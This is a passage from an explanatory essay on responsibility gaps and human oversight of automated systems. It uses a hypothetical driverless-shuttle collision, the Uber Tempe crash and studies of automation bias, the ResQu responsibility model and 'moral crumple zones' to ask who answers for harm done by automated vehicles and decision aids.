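| City transport officer | Whether the shuttles could run | What the company had told her |
| Residents | Nothing about the shuttle | That people crouch among the bags |

An attendant has this control only if she has time to use it. *Designing automated vehicle and traffic systems towards meaningful human control* (Calvert, Johnsen and George, 2024) cites research in which drivers took 2 to 26 seconds to take over from an automated car. She also needs to understand what she is reviewing. Burton and colleagues argue that even when a doctor makes the final decision about a sepsis patient, a narrower gap remains, because she may not be able to tell how the software reached its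 recommendation.

### Four gaps in one collision

In *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence*, Santoni de Sio and Mecacci (2021) argue that the debate has conflated four different problems. The shuttle collision could involve all four.

The *culpability gap* is the one Matthias described, in which nobody deserves blame for the man's broken leg. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci worry that people who can expect to be excused have less reason to be careful. They also think victims need a legitimate target for their resentment, and that without one, people may look for a scapegoat.

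A *moral accountability gap* arises when people cannot explain their decisions to one another. The man asks the fleet manager why the shuttle did not slow down. She can tell him that it treated him as a stationary object, but not why the software had come to treat shapes on that street that way. The engineers may not be able to explain it either. They may never have discussed with her how a shuttle should behave near crouching people.

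A *public accountability gap* exists when citizens cannot get an explanation from a public body. For example, a resident asks the city why it let the company remove the attendants. The transport officer relied on the company's safety analysis, which the company keeps confidential, so she can say who made the assessment but cannot defend it.

The *active responsibility gap* arises before anyone is hurt, when people are unaware of their duty to prevent harm or lack the ability or motivation to fulfil it. The engineers assume that the fleet manager will report odd behaviour on particular streets, while she assumes that they test each update. They may all be conscientious people who would have acted if they had realised the job was theirs.

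These problems can occur separately. If the fleet manager had ignored complaints about shuttles passing too close to people, she would deserve blame, so there would be no culpability gap, but the city still could not explain its approval. Conversely, a complete explanation of what the software had learned might show that nobody was to blame.

Santoni de Sio and Mecacci also deny that responsibility gaps require learning software, since companies and bureaucracies produced them long before such software existed. The Boeing 737 MAX supports this, because MCAS followed fixed rules and Boeing still failed to update its safety assessment as the design changed. In both the Boeing and shuttle cases, the active responsibility gap seems the most important for safety, because closing it could prevent injury.

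### Tracing the harm to an earlier decision

A drunk driver may be unable to control his car when it hits someone, but people still blame him because he was in control when he decided to drink before driving. Philosophers call this tracing. Similarly, the fleet manager could not stop the shuttle that Thursday, but months earlier she had decided to run it without an attendant.

Porter (2021), in *Moral responsibility for unforeseen harms caused by autonomous systems*, treats the use of an autonomous system as delegation, like asking another person to act on one's behalf. In her theory, responsibility for a harm traces back to the people who delegated the task, even if none of them foresaw the harm. These people include those who designed and approved the system and those who put it to use.

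In Porter's account, a harm is *attributable* to the people who delegated to the system, so it is appropriate to assess their conduct. They are also *blameworthy* if they were negligent, if they weighed the risk without considering moral values, or if the purpose of using the system did not justify the risk. The broken leg is therefore attributable to the fleet manager, the engineers and the city's officer, but whether they deserve blame depends on how and why they made their decisions.

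A defender of the responsibility gap could reply that Porter's theory answers a different question. Matthias asked who deserves blame, and if everyone who delegated was careful and had a good purpose, nobody is to blame under Porter's theory either. That reply seems right. But her theory does rule out the common shortcut of declaring a gap just because nobody was in control at the moment of the collision.

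To be responsible for the collision, the fleet manager needed a fair idea of how likely it was that someone would be hurt. She did not have to predict that this man would be hit on this evening, just as a drunk driver does not need to know whom he will hit. The company's records may have contained the information she needed. Suppose attendants pressed the stop button 12 times in their year on board, and recordings show that the shuttle would otherwise have hit someone three of those times. If the shuttle runs the same software and covers the same distance without attendants, she should expect about three collisions a year. If she had those figures, or could easily have asked for them, she cannot say that the collision was unforeseeable.

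Matthias argues that statistics of this kind do not help to assign responsibility, because knowing that 97 percent of lifts work almost perfectly does not guarantee that a given lift will. But a guarantee is the wrong standard for a risk decision. The manager's choice covered thousands of journeys, so she should have considered the expected number of injuries over all of them.

A clean record is harder to judge. Suppose the attendants never had to prevent a collision in 200,000 km. If an event has not happened over a distance *D*, a standard rule of thumb puts the upper limit of its rate, with 95 percent confidence, at about

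3 / *D*

The shuttles' record is therefore compatible with up to one collision every 67,000 km, or three a year if the fleet keeps driving 200,000 km annually. A manager who took the clean record as proof of safety made an avoidable mistake. If she had kept the attendants until the fleet had driven two million kilometres without needing them, the record would have been compatible with at most about one collision every three years, and she would have had a much better excuse.

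Learning complicates this, because the software changes after the record is made. The shuttles began to ignore low shapes only after the attendants had left. Porter, Habli and colleagues point out that safety approval normally assumes the thousandth vehicle will behave like the first, which may be untrue if each one learns from its surroundings. They add that it can be hard to tell a design error from a learned one.

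Still, the engineers could predict that unchecked nightly updates would eventually introduce some dangerous behaviour, even if they could not predict what the software would learn about rubbish bags. The software's learning therefore gives them an excuse for not foreseeing the specific error, but it also gave them a reason to check the updates. The excuse is weaker still if the company releases software in fixed versions, as Waymo did when it corrected its cars' behaviour around school buses, because somebody then has to approve each version.

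Tracing can also lead to a decision that was right. Suppose the attendants had saved some pedestrians but had seriously injured a larger number of passengers by stopping needlessly. Removing the attendants was then justified, and if the company also took reasonable care with the updates, the man's injury resulted from residual risk. This is probably the clearest example of a responsibility gap and one of the least troubling.

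### The problem of many hands

The shuttle company is a simpler case than most. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci describe an automated car that depends on its driver, a carmaker, two software companies, data from other drivers, a standards agency, a traffic authority and a licensing body. When so many people contribute to an outcome, it can be difficult even in principle to say who is responsible. The political theorist Dennis Thompson named this the problem of many hands in 1980. Ryan and colleagues report his warning that some people then unfairly escape blame and others are unfairly blamed.

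A person's blame for a decision does not necessarily shrink as more people contribute to it, because blame is not a fixed amount to divide. If ten managers all knew that attendants had prevented three collisions and all signed the order to remove the attendants, each could be as blameworthy as if she had signed alone.

The number of people involved matters mainly because knowledge is divided among them. One engineer knows that the software is learning to ignore stationary shapes. The route planner knows when residents put out their rubbish. A clerk has a letter from a resident who was nearly hit while tying her shoelace, and the finance department knows that the attendants are leaving. Any of them could fail to foresee the collision without being careless, though someone who knew all four facts would have seen the danger.

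The company decides whether anyone has the job of putting such facts together. At Uber, nobody had the sole job of noticing that the restrictions on braking became more dangerous when the company sent out one operator instead of two. Someone senior had chosen to run the tests that way. The many-hands problem can therefore move responsibility upwards, from people who each knew too little to the executives who didn't have anyone combine what those people knew. There isn't always someone to blame, because even a well-run company can miss a connection.

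Ryan and colleagues encountered the many-hands problem in their analysis of the Uber crash. They hold the company answerable for its inadequate risk assessment but name no individual, because the accident report identified none. They also cite research that found pressure to deliver, driven by fears for the organisation's survival, and staff who felt discouraged from raising safety concerns. An engineer could offer that pressure as a partial excuse, but it would be a poor excuse for the managers who created it.

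### Critics who deny or shrink the gap

Several philosophers think Matthias and Sparrow were wrong from the start. Johannes Himmelreich, in *Responsibility for Killer Robots* (2019), rejects the assumption that commanders have no control over whether an autonomous weapon does unjustified harm. A commander can decide whether to use the weapon, even if she doesn't control each step it takes. Similarly, the fleet manager could have left the shuttle in the depot. This is a good reply about control, but it does not settle whether the manager knew enough about the danger.

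In *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap* (2021), Daniel Tigard argues that moral responsibility is a practice that can adapt to new technology. People can demand an explanation, insist on changes or correct the system, even if they cannot resent it as they would a careless driver. He is right that blame is only one response to harm. But correcting the system will not satisfy someone who thinks an injured person is owed somebody to blame.

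Peter Königs argues in *Artificial intelligence and responsibility gaps* (2022) that the burden of proof is on those who worry about such gaps, and that they have not made clear when gaps occur or why they would be bad. Matthias himself accepts that some harms are nobody's fault. If an ordinary rover is lost in a Martian sandstorm because radio signals take 20 minutes to arrive, he thinks nobody is responsible and society should bear the cost. One can fairly ask why the learning rover is so different.

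Santoni de Sio and Mecacci suggest that responsibility gaps weaken people's incentive to be careful. This is plausible, but they offer no measurements, and companies still have to worry about lawsuits, regulators and customers. The argument needs evidence that people who escape blame take more risks with automated systems.

In *The risks of autonomous machines* (2023), Frank Hindriks and Herman Veluwenkamp argue that there are no responsibility gaps. In their view, either a harm is blameless, or designers, manufacturers, regulators or others deserve indirect blame for it. They propose asking instead whether the machine's level of risk is morally acceptable. If it is not, they say there is a *control gap*.

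For the shuttle, this means asking whether the software is safe enough around people at the kerb, which engineers can do before the first journey. The proposal focuses on prevention rather than on a search for culprits who may not exist. However, it requires a standard of acceptable risk, which driverless vehicles still lack. It also leaves the other gaps open. Even if the shuttle's risk was acceptable and nobody was to blame for the injury, the city may be unable to explain why it approved removing the attendants.

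The disagreement is partly about what counts as a responsibility gap. All sides could accept that the man was hurt and that nobody acted wrongly. Hindriks and Veluwenkamp would call this a blameless harm, while Matthias would see a gap, because a human driver who hit the man in the same way might well have deserved blame.

In *Responsibility Gaps and Technology*, Oimann and Tollon connect such disputes to an older one about *reactive attitudes*, responses such as resentment and gratitude that the philosopher P.F. Strawson made central to moral responsibility in 1962. If holding someone responsible is essentially a matter of these attitudes, a victim with nobody to resent may have lost something important. The competing view is that responsibility depends only on what people controlled and knew, in which case nothing is missing when nobody did wrong, and more facts about the shuttle would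 not decide between the two views.

### Could a gap be welcome?

Mainz, Munch and Bjerring go further and argue that there is a reason to welcome responsibility gaps, though other reasons may outweigh it, because being responsible for wrongdoing can be bad for a person. Suppose a bored attendant looks away and fails to press the button. A man is injured, and she has also done something wrong that she may have to live with for years. If software makes the same error and nobody deserves blame, the man is no worse off, and nobody suffers the further harm of being responsible for his injury.

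This argument seems correct, but it matters little compared with the injury itself. If removing the attendants led to even one more broken leg a year, it would be hard to justify on the grounds that nobody had to feel guilty. The argument matters most when people and software would do about the same amount of harm.

Ryan and colleagues reject leaving responsibility gaps alone. They want to clarify and reduce them where possible, so that nobody is blamed unfairly and everyone can learn from the accident. Their position is closer to that of Mainz and colleagues than it appears. If a gap is real, an investigation should show that nobody deserves blame, and Mainz and colleagues see some value in that outcome. If nobody investigates the collision, people can still blame whoever was nearest.

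Companies also have an incentive to claim a responsibility gap that does not exist. Rubel, Castro and Pham (2021) use the term *agency laundering* for cases where someone obscures their own responsibility by having a technology act, and lets this stop others from demanding an account. The shuttle company could truthfully announce that its software had learned on its own to ignore low shapes, but this would leave out the people who decided to install each night's update without checking it.

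### Asking for reasons before assigning blame

An inquiry can begin with answerability, the duty to justify what one did, before anyone knows who, if anyone, deserves blame. The injured man can ask the fleet manager what the attendants' records showed and why she thought the shuttles no longer needed attendants. He can ask the engineers why nobody tested the updates, and the city's officer what evidence she requested. Whether they deserve blame may depend on how good their answers are.

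Answerability suits decisions that nobody revisited, because each person has to justify her own part, whether or not she could have stopped the shuttle that evening. But the threshold for being answerable is low, so we can infer little from it about how much someone is at fault. In their analysis of the Uber crash, Ryan and colleagues hold both the safety driver and the company answerable, and say that the victim, Elaine Herzberg, would have been answerable for where she crossed if she had survived. They suggest developing criteria for deciding who is answerable, perhaps based on how much each person contributed to the outcome.

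Some people will be unable to give a useful answer. Heilbrunn (2026), in *Algorithmic governance and the diffusion of responsibility*, argues that automated decision-making leaves responsibility in place but changes the conditions under which people can exercise it, as organisations increasingly separate judgement from decision-making. The fleet manager may have signed the order because a dashboard showed a good safety score. She made the decision, but the judgement about risk was in a formula she had never examined. She can still explain why she trusted the score, and if she had no good reason, that is her own failing.

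Champagne and Tonkens, in *Bridging the responsibility gap in automated warfare*, suggest that a person of sufficiently high standing could fill the gap in advance by accepting "blank check" responsibility for whatever a military robot does. Merely volunteering for blame probably doesn't make someone deserve it, but a person can promise to answer questions. If the head of the shuttle company agreed beforehand to explain every collision in public, she would have a strong reason to find out how the software learned and who checked it, and she could hardly plead ignorance after a collision.

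Calvert and colleagues similarly argue that, in the design of automated vehicles, it should be possible to identify at least one person who understands what the system can do and knows that others may hold her morally responsible for its behaviour. For the shuttles, that person would also need the authority to put the attendants back or take the fleet off the road, because otherwise the company would only have chosen someone in advance to take the blame.

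## Does keeping a human reviewer prevent errors and settle who answers for them?

If the shuttle company in the last example put its attendants back, somebody could again stop the shuttle, and the injured man would know whom to ask. But both benefits depend on what an attendant can do in practice. She would have to notice a rare error after weeks of uneventful rides. If she had no real chance of stopping the shuttle in time, her presence would be little evidence of who caused the injury.

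### The hardest tasks and the least practice

The classic account of the first problem is *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983), which draws on factories and chemical plants. It points out that designers who regard operators as unreliable try to replace them with automation, but leave them every task the designers could not work out how to automate. The operator ends up with an arbitrary collection of jobs, including the hardest one in the plant, which is to take over when something has gone wrong.

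An operator who mostly monitors also gets little practice at taking over. Bainbridge describes how an experienced operator brings a process smoothly to a new level with a few adjustments, while a beginner overshoots and corrects repeatedly. Physical skills fade without use, so an expert who has watched screens for years may have become a beginner again. Operators tend to take over when the process is already behaving oddly, which requires more skill than usual. *Hazard perception in manual and hands-off Level 2 driving* cites an experiment showing a similar problem in cars. Drivers who took over from automatic steering to avoid an obstacle drove less stably, swerved further and came closer to a collision.

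A person who takes over also needs to know what has been happening. According to Bainbridge, operators of manual plants would come in 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for the process. Someone who has to act at once can't do this and must decide with very little information.

Bainbridge cites experiments showing that even highly motivated people cannot monitor a system effectively for more than about half an hour if almost nothing happens. An automatic alarm can monitor the system instead, but then somebody has to notice when the alarm fails. Making operators keep a log doesn't solve this, because people can write down numbers without paying attention to them.

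Bainbridge argues that a person assigned to monitor a computer's decisions has been given "an impossible task". A plant's managers install the computer because it decides faster than a person and takes more factors into account. The person therefore cannot verify in real time that the computer is following its rules, and can only judge whether its decisions look acceptable. If she disagrees with one, she is relying on judgement that the managers have already concluded is worse than the computer's.

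In her paper, Bainbridge argues from examples and offers few measurements. She does not oppose automation, and for failures that develop within seconds, as in some nuclear reactors, she wants a reliable automatic response. If engineers cannot provide one and the consequences of failure are unacceptable, she thinks nobody should build the plant. For slower failures, she recommends regular practice, on the real controls or a simulator. The best automated systems may need the most spending on training, because their operators rarely have to intervene. That spending may offset some of what a company hoped to save on staff by automating.

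### How often people catch wrong advice

Psychologists distinguish two kinds of error that people make when they rely too much on automation. In an error of omission, they miss a problem because the system did not flag it, and in an error of commission, they follow wrong advice. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that researchers have found both kinds in aviation and monitoring tasks. Automation complacency leads mainly to errors of omission, as in the Tempe crash. But most recent experiments study how people respond to advice, because researchers can easily give someone a wrong recommendation and see whether they follow it.

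*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment in which Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on the standard scale of suspicion for cancer. The radiologists believed that a new AI product was suggesting a rating for each scan, but the researchers had chosen the suggestions themselves. The researchers made the first ten suggestions correct to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 wrong.

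The table compares this study with two others that allow an estimate of how often people rejected good advice. In *Transparent systems, opaque results*, a computer aid recommended a left or right manoeuvre. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) tested four ways of presenting AI advice that drew on several kinds of data and was right 75 percent of the time.

| Reviewers | Resisted wrong advice | Departed from right advice |
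|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced radiologists | 20% | 20% |
| Very experienced radiologists | 46% | 18% |
| People choosing a manoeuvre | 43% | 25% |
| People given advice from several kinds of data | 39% | 28% |

The radiologists' figures measure something slightly different from the others because they count correct ratings. A radiologist who rejected a wrong suggestion but chose another wrong rating counts as having failed to resist the suggestion.

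None of these groups caught even half of the wrong advice. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, participants rejected 30.5 percent of all advice (second column) and caught 39 percent of the errors, not much better than the 30.5 percent they would have caught by rejecting advice at random at the same rate. Per 1,000 decisions, they rejected about 97 of the 250 wrong recommendations and 208 of the 750 right ones. By the break-even condition for human review, these rejections help only if a needless override does less than half as much harm as an uncorrected error.

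Better displays did not solve this problem. The four ways of presenting advice in that experiment changed how readily people followed it, but not how well they distinguished good advice from bad. In the manoeuvre experiment, people who saw more of how the aid worked followed its wrong advice in 60.6 percent of cases, compared with 51.3 percent for people who saw less, a difference that could be due to chance.

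Other results are less discouraging. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a study of pathologists, cites a meta-analysis of older clinical experiments in which wrong advice raised the likelihood of a wrong judgement by 26 percent. That is a relative increase, so a doctor who would otherwise be wrong in 20 percent of cases would be wrong in about 25 percent. *Clinicians’ Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes*, a pilot study mostly of nurses, found that participants accepted half of the incorrect recommendations, and contrasts this with 223 dermatologists who mostly relied on their own judgement. The pilot participants trusted the wrong recommendations less on average than the right ones, so they seem to have sensed a problem even though they often accepted the advice.

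Some of the worst results may come from participants who had no reason to try. The *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found over-reliance and four that did not. Five of the nine recruited online workers for tasks in which they had no stake or expertise, such as predicting whether a criminal would reoffend. All four studies without over-reliance had experts doing work like their own. The mammogram study weakens this explanation, since it tested radiologists on a radiologist's task. However, its system was wrong in 30 percent of the later cases, far more than anyone would tolerate in a braking system, and no patient's treatment depended on the answer.

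It is hard to say which way such differences shift the result. A reviewer will probably try harder when someone's life is at stake than a volunteer would in a study. But if her system errs once in 10,000 decisions, she will have correctly followed it thousands of times before she first has reason to disagree. Complacency develops through that long experience, which an afternoon in a laboratory can hardly reproduce.

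Advice that misleads people in some cases can still improve their decisions overall. In *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, participants interpreted X-ray images before and after seeing AI feedback. Their accuracy rose by 13.4 percentage points when the AI was right and fell by 4.8 points when it was wrong. If those effects stayed the same, the feedback would help on average if the AI was right more than about a quarter of the time. Students lost 9.6 points when the AI was wrong, so for them it would have to be right more than about 42 percent of the time. Students also became 3.4 points less accurate overall on images that showed disease or injury, so accuracy can rise on average while falling on the cases that matter most.

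### Conditions for a useful second look

People follow wrong advice much less often when they can check the answer themselves. In *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), on rounds where participants could confirm the right answer by eye, the general public followed wrong advice 9.0 percent of the time and US Military Academy cadets did so 3.9 percent of the time. Both rates are far below those in the table above, though training may not explain the gap between the two groups, because cadets differ from the public in many ways. Ease of checking also seems to determine whether explanations help. According to the research review in *Trusting the Tool* (2026), explanations can increase over-reliance, but they reduce it when checking the AI's output is easy compared with doing the whole task unaided. A remote operator who can look through a second camera is therefore probably better able to catch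 a mistake than one who gets a paragraph on why the software classified the road as clear.

Correcting the AI's mistakes also has to be easy. The *International AI Safety Report* describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people reviewed labels suggested by AI. They corrected fewer wrong labels when a correction took extra effort, and people who thought well of AI also corrected fewer. If accepting a decision takes one click and rejecting it requires a form, a company can expect more wrong approvals, even from staff who see the error.

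One remedy is to have the reviewer decide before seeing the system's answer. *Trusting the Tool* reports that this reduces over-reliance, and *Beyond AI advice* (2026), a reanalysis of several experiments, reports that people and AI are more accurate together if they judge independently and someone combines their answers afterwards. But when the AI's advice was wrong, the experiment in *AI-augmented decision-making in face matching* found no significant difference between people who saw the advice from the start and people who answered first. The AI was wrong in few cases, so the experiment could have missed an effect. In about 26 percent of those cases, people had already made the same mistake on their own, and changing the order of the answers cannot prevent such errors.

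Deciding first also takes time, which a driver doesn't have, but she can stay involved in the driving. *Driver Adaptation to Partially Automated Driving in Urban Environments* studied people who repeatedly drove a partly automated car in a city. Those who had to take over when the system reached its limits trusted it less and monitored the road better, with fewer long glances away. The takeovers may have reminded them that the system was fallible, or steering may have kept them engaged.

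Bainbridge argued against making systems fail on purpose to keep people alert, because operators would stop trusting the computer. She mentions a study in which a computer aid made performance worse because operators made every decision themselves and then also had to check the aid. Handing control back at planned times avoids artificial failures. Johnson's (2025) meta-analysis, *Teaming With Technology*, found that systems that shift tasks between people and machines as conditions change reliably reduce workload and moderately improve performance. Most of that evidence comes from industrial settings, where people don't have to take over a vehicle moving at 50 km/h.

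Other measures have weaker support. Ethical Psychology (2026) summarises a systematic review of 74 studies that lists several ways to reduce over-reliance: training users, displaying confidence levels, giving information instead of a recommendation, and emphasising the user's accountability. People probably check more carefully when they have to answer for the result, but accountability cannot give them information or time they lack.

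The attendant also needs the power to act. Chiodo, Müller and colleagues (2025), in *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop*, cite four conditions for effective oversight: the person understands the system, has the self-control to act on her own judgement, can intervene effectively, and shares the aims of the oversight. An attendant who understands the shuttle perfectly is of little use if her manager docks her pay whenever it arrives late. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) adds that good oversight has to reduce the risks from people as well as from the AI. An organisation that gives the attendant a stop button should therefore also record how often she presses it needlessly.

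### Measuring how much the human determines

A reviewer can have the authority to overrule a system but so rarely use it well that the system determines nearly every outcome. In *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation*, Douer and Meyer (2018) propose measuring the human's contribution as the share of variation in outcomes that remains unexplained once one knows everything the automation measured, concluded and recommended.

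The measure uses entropy, which in information theory is the amount of uncertainty about a result. If a result *x* has probability *p*(*x*), the entropy is

*H*(*X*) = −Σ *p*(*x*) log₂ *p*(*x*)

It is zero when the result is certain, and one bit for a fair coin. The human's share of causal responsibility for the final action *Z* is

Resp(*Z*) = *H*(*Z* | *Y*₁ … *Y*ₘ, *Y*ₐ, *Y*ₛ) / *H*(*Z*)

Here *Y*₁ to *Y*ₘ are the automation's measurements, *Y*ₐ is its analysis and *Y*ₛ is the action it selects. The vertical bar means "given that we know". If the automation only sorts each case into one of two classes, *Y*, and a person then makes the final decision, *X*, the formula reduces to

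Resp(*Z*) = (*H*(*X*,*Y*) − *H*(*Y*)) / *H*(*X*)

where *H*(*X*,*Y*) is the entropy of the two taken together.

Suppose that software examines 1,000 objects in the road and flags 200 of them as hazards. A remote operator makes the final decision. She stops the car for 180 of the flagged objects and for 20 of the 800 others. The software flags 20 percent of the objects and she stops for 20 percent, so *H*(*Y*) and *H*(*X*) are both 0.722 bits. The four combinations have probabilities of 0.18, 0.02, 0.02 and 0.78, which makes *H*(*X*,*Y*) 0.951 bits. Her share is

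(0.951 − 0.722) / 0.722 ≈ 0.32

or 32 percent, although she departed from the software's classification in only 4 percent of cases. The next table compares her with three other operators.

| Operator | Stops for 200 flagged objects | Stops for 800 others | Human share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always follows the software | 200 | 0 | 0% |
| Sometimes overrules it | 180 | 20 | 32% |
| Ignores it | 40 | 160 | 100% |
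| Always does the opposite | 0 | 800 | 0% |

A high score does not prove that the review was good. In the last two rows, the operator who ignores the software might be an expert with a better camera, or she might be stopping at random. The operator who always does the opposite of the software scores zero, even though she reverses every decision, because the software's output predicts everything she does. The formula measures how much an operator adds that the software does not predict, so someone still has to check whether what she adds is any good.

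Douer and Meyer avoid most of this problem by assuming a rational operator. They calculate her share for a weapon system that has to distinguish targets from similar-looking objects. Detection sensitivity measures how well she or the automation can do this. It is the distance, in standard deviations, between the average target and the average non-target on whatever scale they observe. If the automation is more than twice as sensitive as she is, her share falls below 20 percent, and if it is more than three times as sensitive, her share is close to zero. If both are equally good, her share is 40 to 60 percent. If both are equally poor, it is 60 to 80 percent, because she gets little useful information from the automation.

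The reviewer's share can also rise when her priorities differ from those built into the automation. When the automation was three times as sensitive as she was, her share was below 10 percent if the same weights for possible errors applied to both. It rose to between 40 and 50 percent when their thresholds for acting differed more than tenfold, because a rational person relies less on advice based on different priorities.

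These results describe a best case. The model assumes that the operator knows exactly how good the automation is and makes the best use of its output. It also assumes that her information is uncorrelated with the automation's, as if one used a camera and the other used radar, and that the system does not change over time, so neither learns or gets tired. The model leaves out how long a decision takes, so a person who must approve each action gets the same score as one who may veto it before it happens, although the second can affect the outcome by doing nothing. A real operator who shares the automation's sensor and has two seconds to react may therefore determine much less of the outcome than these results indicate.

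The score is an average over many cases, so it cannot establish who was responsible for a given accident. Douer and Meyer contrast it with an older measure for single past events. That measure gives each party a responsibility of 1/(*N* + 1), where *N* is the smallest number of other changes needed before that party's action would have made a difference. If a car and its safety driver both failed to brake, and either could have prevented the collision, *N* is zero for both and each scores 1. A driver can therefore have almost no influence on outcomes over a year and still have been able to prevent a particular collision. Her low average influence doesn't excuse her, but it is a reason to ask why the company relied on her.

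### Three ways to involve a person

While ResQu describes how people and automation behave together, Chiodo and colleagues examine what the design allows a person to do. They borrow the idea of an oracle machine from computability theory, the study of what computers can solve in principle. An oracle machine is a program that can pause, send a question to an outside source and continue with the answer, and in their scheme the person is that source.

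They then ask whether the program includes any real questions for her. A question is real if her answer can send the program down paths with different possible results. Being able to halt the program does not count. This gives three designs, which they illustrate with a route planner for a driver.

| Design | What the person can do | Counterpart in the theory | Route planner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trivial monitoring | Let the program continue or stop it | A total function: the result does not depend on her | Accept or reject one route |
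| Endpoint action | Answer one real question, which settles the result | A many-one reduction: the program asks once, then ends | Choose from several routes |
| Involved interaction | Answer several real questions along the way | A Turing reduction: the program can ask repeatedly | Set times, stops and priorities as the plan develops |

The scheme makes it harder to pass off a token reviewer as meaningful oversight. A company might show a regulator a screen on which an employee answers 20 questions about each decision. If the program reaches the same result whatever she answers, she is only monitoring it. Chiodo and colleagues admit that this can be hard to prove from outside, because someone has to analyse the program itself rather than just look at an example question.

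Chiodo and colleagues recommend aiming for more than trivial monitoring where possible, which suits loan applications and route planning better than it suits vehicles. A program can halt without producing output, but a car that halts is left standing in a traffic lane, and an aircraft in flight cannot halt. For the shuttle, an attendant with a clear view and a stop button might prevent more injuries than an office employee who answers detailed questions, even though the scheme ranks the attendant's involvement lower. Chiodo and colleagues recognise that stopping a machine can be a crucial safety role. Relying on a person to answer a real question can also cause harm, as it did in Austin, where a remote agent's wrong answer sent a Waymo car past a school bus.

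Chiodo and colleagues classify the Uber test car in Tempe as trivial monitoring, a slightly awkward fit because the operator could steer as well as brake. But the failures they list show how little the design supported her. Uber expected operators to hover their hands over the wheel and a foot over the brake without touching either, because a touch would switch off the self-driving mode. The car had driven itself for 19 minutes before the crash without her needing to do anything. The paper sorts such failures into five groups, all of which it finds in Tempe: the machine, the workflow, the interface, the person, and outside pressures such as unreasonable laws. The groups come from consultations with start-ups between 2020 and 2022 and from earlier research, so they serve as a checklist and don't show how common each failure is.

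Chiodo and colleagues also claim that there is an unavoidable trade-off between explaining a decision and assigning responsibility for it. When a person and a program exchange many questions and answers, an investigator can follow the reasoning through those exchanges but will find it hard to tell which answer or calculation determined the outcome. When the person only gives a single approval at the end, their contribution is easy to identify, but the reasoning before it remains hidden.

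The trade-off is plausible, but the paper's argument for it is informal and not derived from the theory. It may also be partly avoidable. If a company keeps complete logs, engineers can rerun the program with one of the person's answers changed and see whether the result changes. This is less reliable when her later answers depended on earlier ones, because the engineers would have to guess what she would have said.

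The other side of the trade-off has a more serious problem. A reviewer's signature at the end of the process makes it easy to find someone to hold responsible, but not necessarily the right person. If she approved a recommendation that nobody in her position could have checked, the simple design clearly assigns responsibility to the wrong person.

### The person who absorbs the blame

In 2019, the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish called a person in this position a "moral crumple zone". A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Similarly, a human operator absorbs the blame for a failure and protects the technology, even though she had limited control over it. Tom Lawton and colleagues later described doctors who use AI recommendations as potential "liability sinks". Elish was mostly concerned with blame and Lawton's group with liability, but the idea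 is the same.

Shielding a company from blame can make the next accident more likely. Chiodo and colleagues warn that a faulty system can stay in use when an operator takes the blame for its failures. A company can dismiss an inattentive attendant, tell the public that it has dealt with the cause, and then have another attendant supervise the same software.

Safety researchers have long objected to accident explanations that consider only the operator's actions. Kroll, Smart and colleagues (2026), in *Unsafe at any AUC*, argue that accidents usually have several interacting causes and can happen even when every component works as specified. They recommend assuming that operators acted in good faith on the information they had. They also criticise approaches to AI safety that shift responsibility to front-line developers and users.

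Some operators who get blamed really are negligent, so not all of them are crumple zones. Chiodo and colleagues make an exception for people who are malicious or seriously negligent, though they add that designers should build in protection even against them. For the cases in between, a useful test is what other competent people would have done in the same position. An attendant who missed the man among the rubbish bags bears some responsibility if nine out of ten attendants would have seen him and stopped. But if nine out of ten would have missed him too, the company relied on a safeguard that did not work, and it could have found this out by testing attendants beforehand. Experiments like those on advice can measure this catch rate, which is useful evidence about whether blame is fair as well as about safety.

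### Whom people blame when both fail

Whether operators are blamed unfairly depends partly on how other people judge them. Awad, Levine and colleagues (2018), in *Blaming humans in autonomous vehicle accidents*, tested this with short fictional stories in which a car kills a pedestrian. Each car had a main driver and a second driver who was supposed to correct the first one's mistakes, and either could be human or machine. In September 2017, 786 Americans recruited online each read about one kind of car. They rated, on 100-point scales, how much each driver was to blame and how far each had caused the death. The two ratings were similar, so the researchers combined them.

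In one story, the main driver was on a safe course and the second driver wrongly steered into the pedestrian. Participants blamed whoever made the mistake, about equally whether it was a human or a machine. In the other, the main driver was heading for the pedestrian and the second driver failed to step in, so both had made a mistake.

| Main driver | Second driver | Rating for main driver | Rating for second driver |
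|---|---|---|---|
| Human | Human | 74 | 74 |
| Machine | Human | 57 | 73 |
| Human | Machine | 78 | 53 |
| Machine | Machine | 68 | 69 |

When both the driver and the monitor failed, people rated the machine as less responsible if it shared the car with a human, whether the machine was driving or monitoring. Participants considered humans and machines equally competent, so a low opinion of the machine's abilities does not explain the difference.

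The human monitor did not get extra blame in this experiment. Her rating was 73 with a machine at the wheel and 74 with another human. The machine's rating fell from 68 to 57 when it was the main driver. The result therefore supports only part of the crumple-zone idea. A human in the car seems to shield the machine from blame, but her own blame does not visibly rise in return. In a real case, with one defendant in court and limited public attention, the effect on her could still be much the same as if she had taken on the machine's share.

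A second experiment with 779 people found the same pattern. For a missed intervention, participants gave the car, or the company that made it, 76 points when the car was fully autonomous and 60 when a human monitor was on board. They still held a person in the fully autonomous car partly responsible, giving her about 33 points, even though she had no part in driving it.

The effect did not appear in a third experiment, in which 973 people read about cars that had to hit either one pedestrian or five. Awad and colleagues suggest that the effect may not extend to dilemmas, where it is less clear what counts as a mistake. They also compare their findings with the first fatal crash of a Tesla on Autopilot, in 2016. Much of the press coverage concerned a rumour that the driver had been watching a film, but investigators found no evidence for it.

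Awad and colleagues conclude that juries may be too lenient with manufacturers when a driver has also made a mistake, which would give companies less reason to improve their cars. They suggest that national safety rules may be needed. These conclusions go well beyond the evidence, which consists of ratings of one-paragraph stories. Participants knew that monitoring was the second driver's job, but not how long she had been watching or how much warning she had. A jury can hear evidence on both if someone has a reason to present it.

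## Who is legally liable when an automated system causes a loss?

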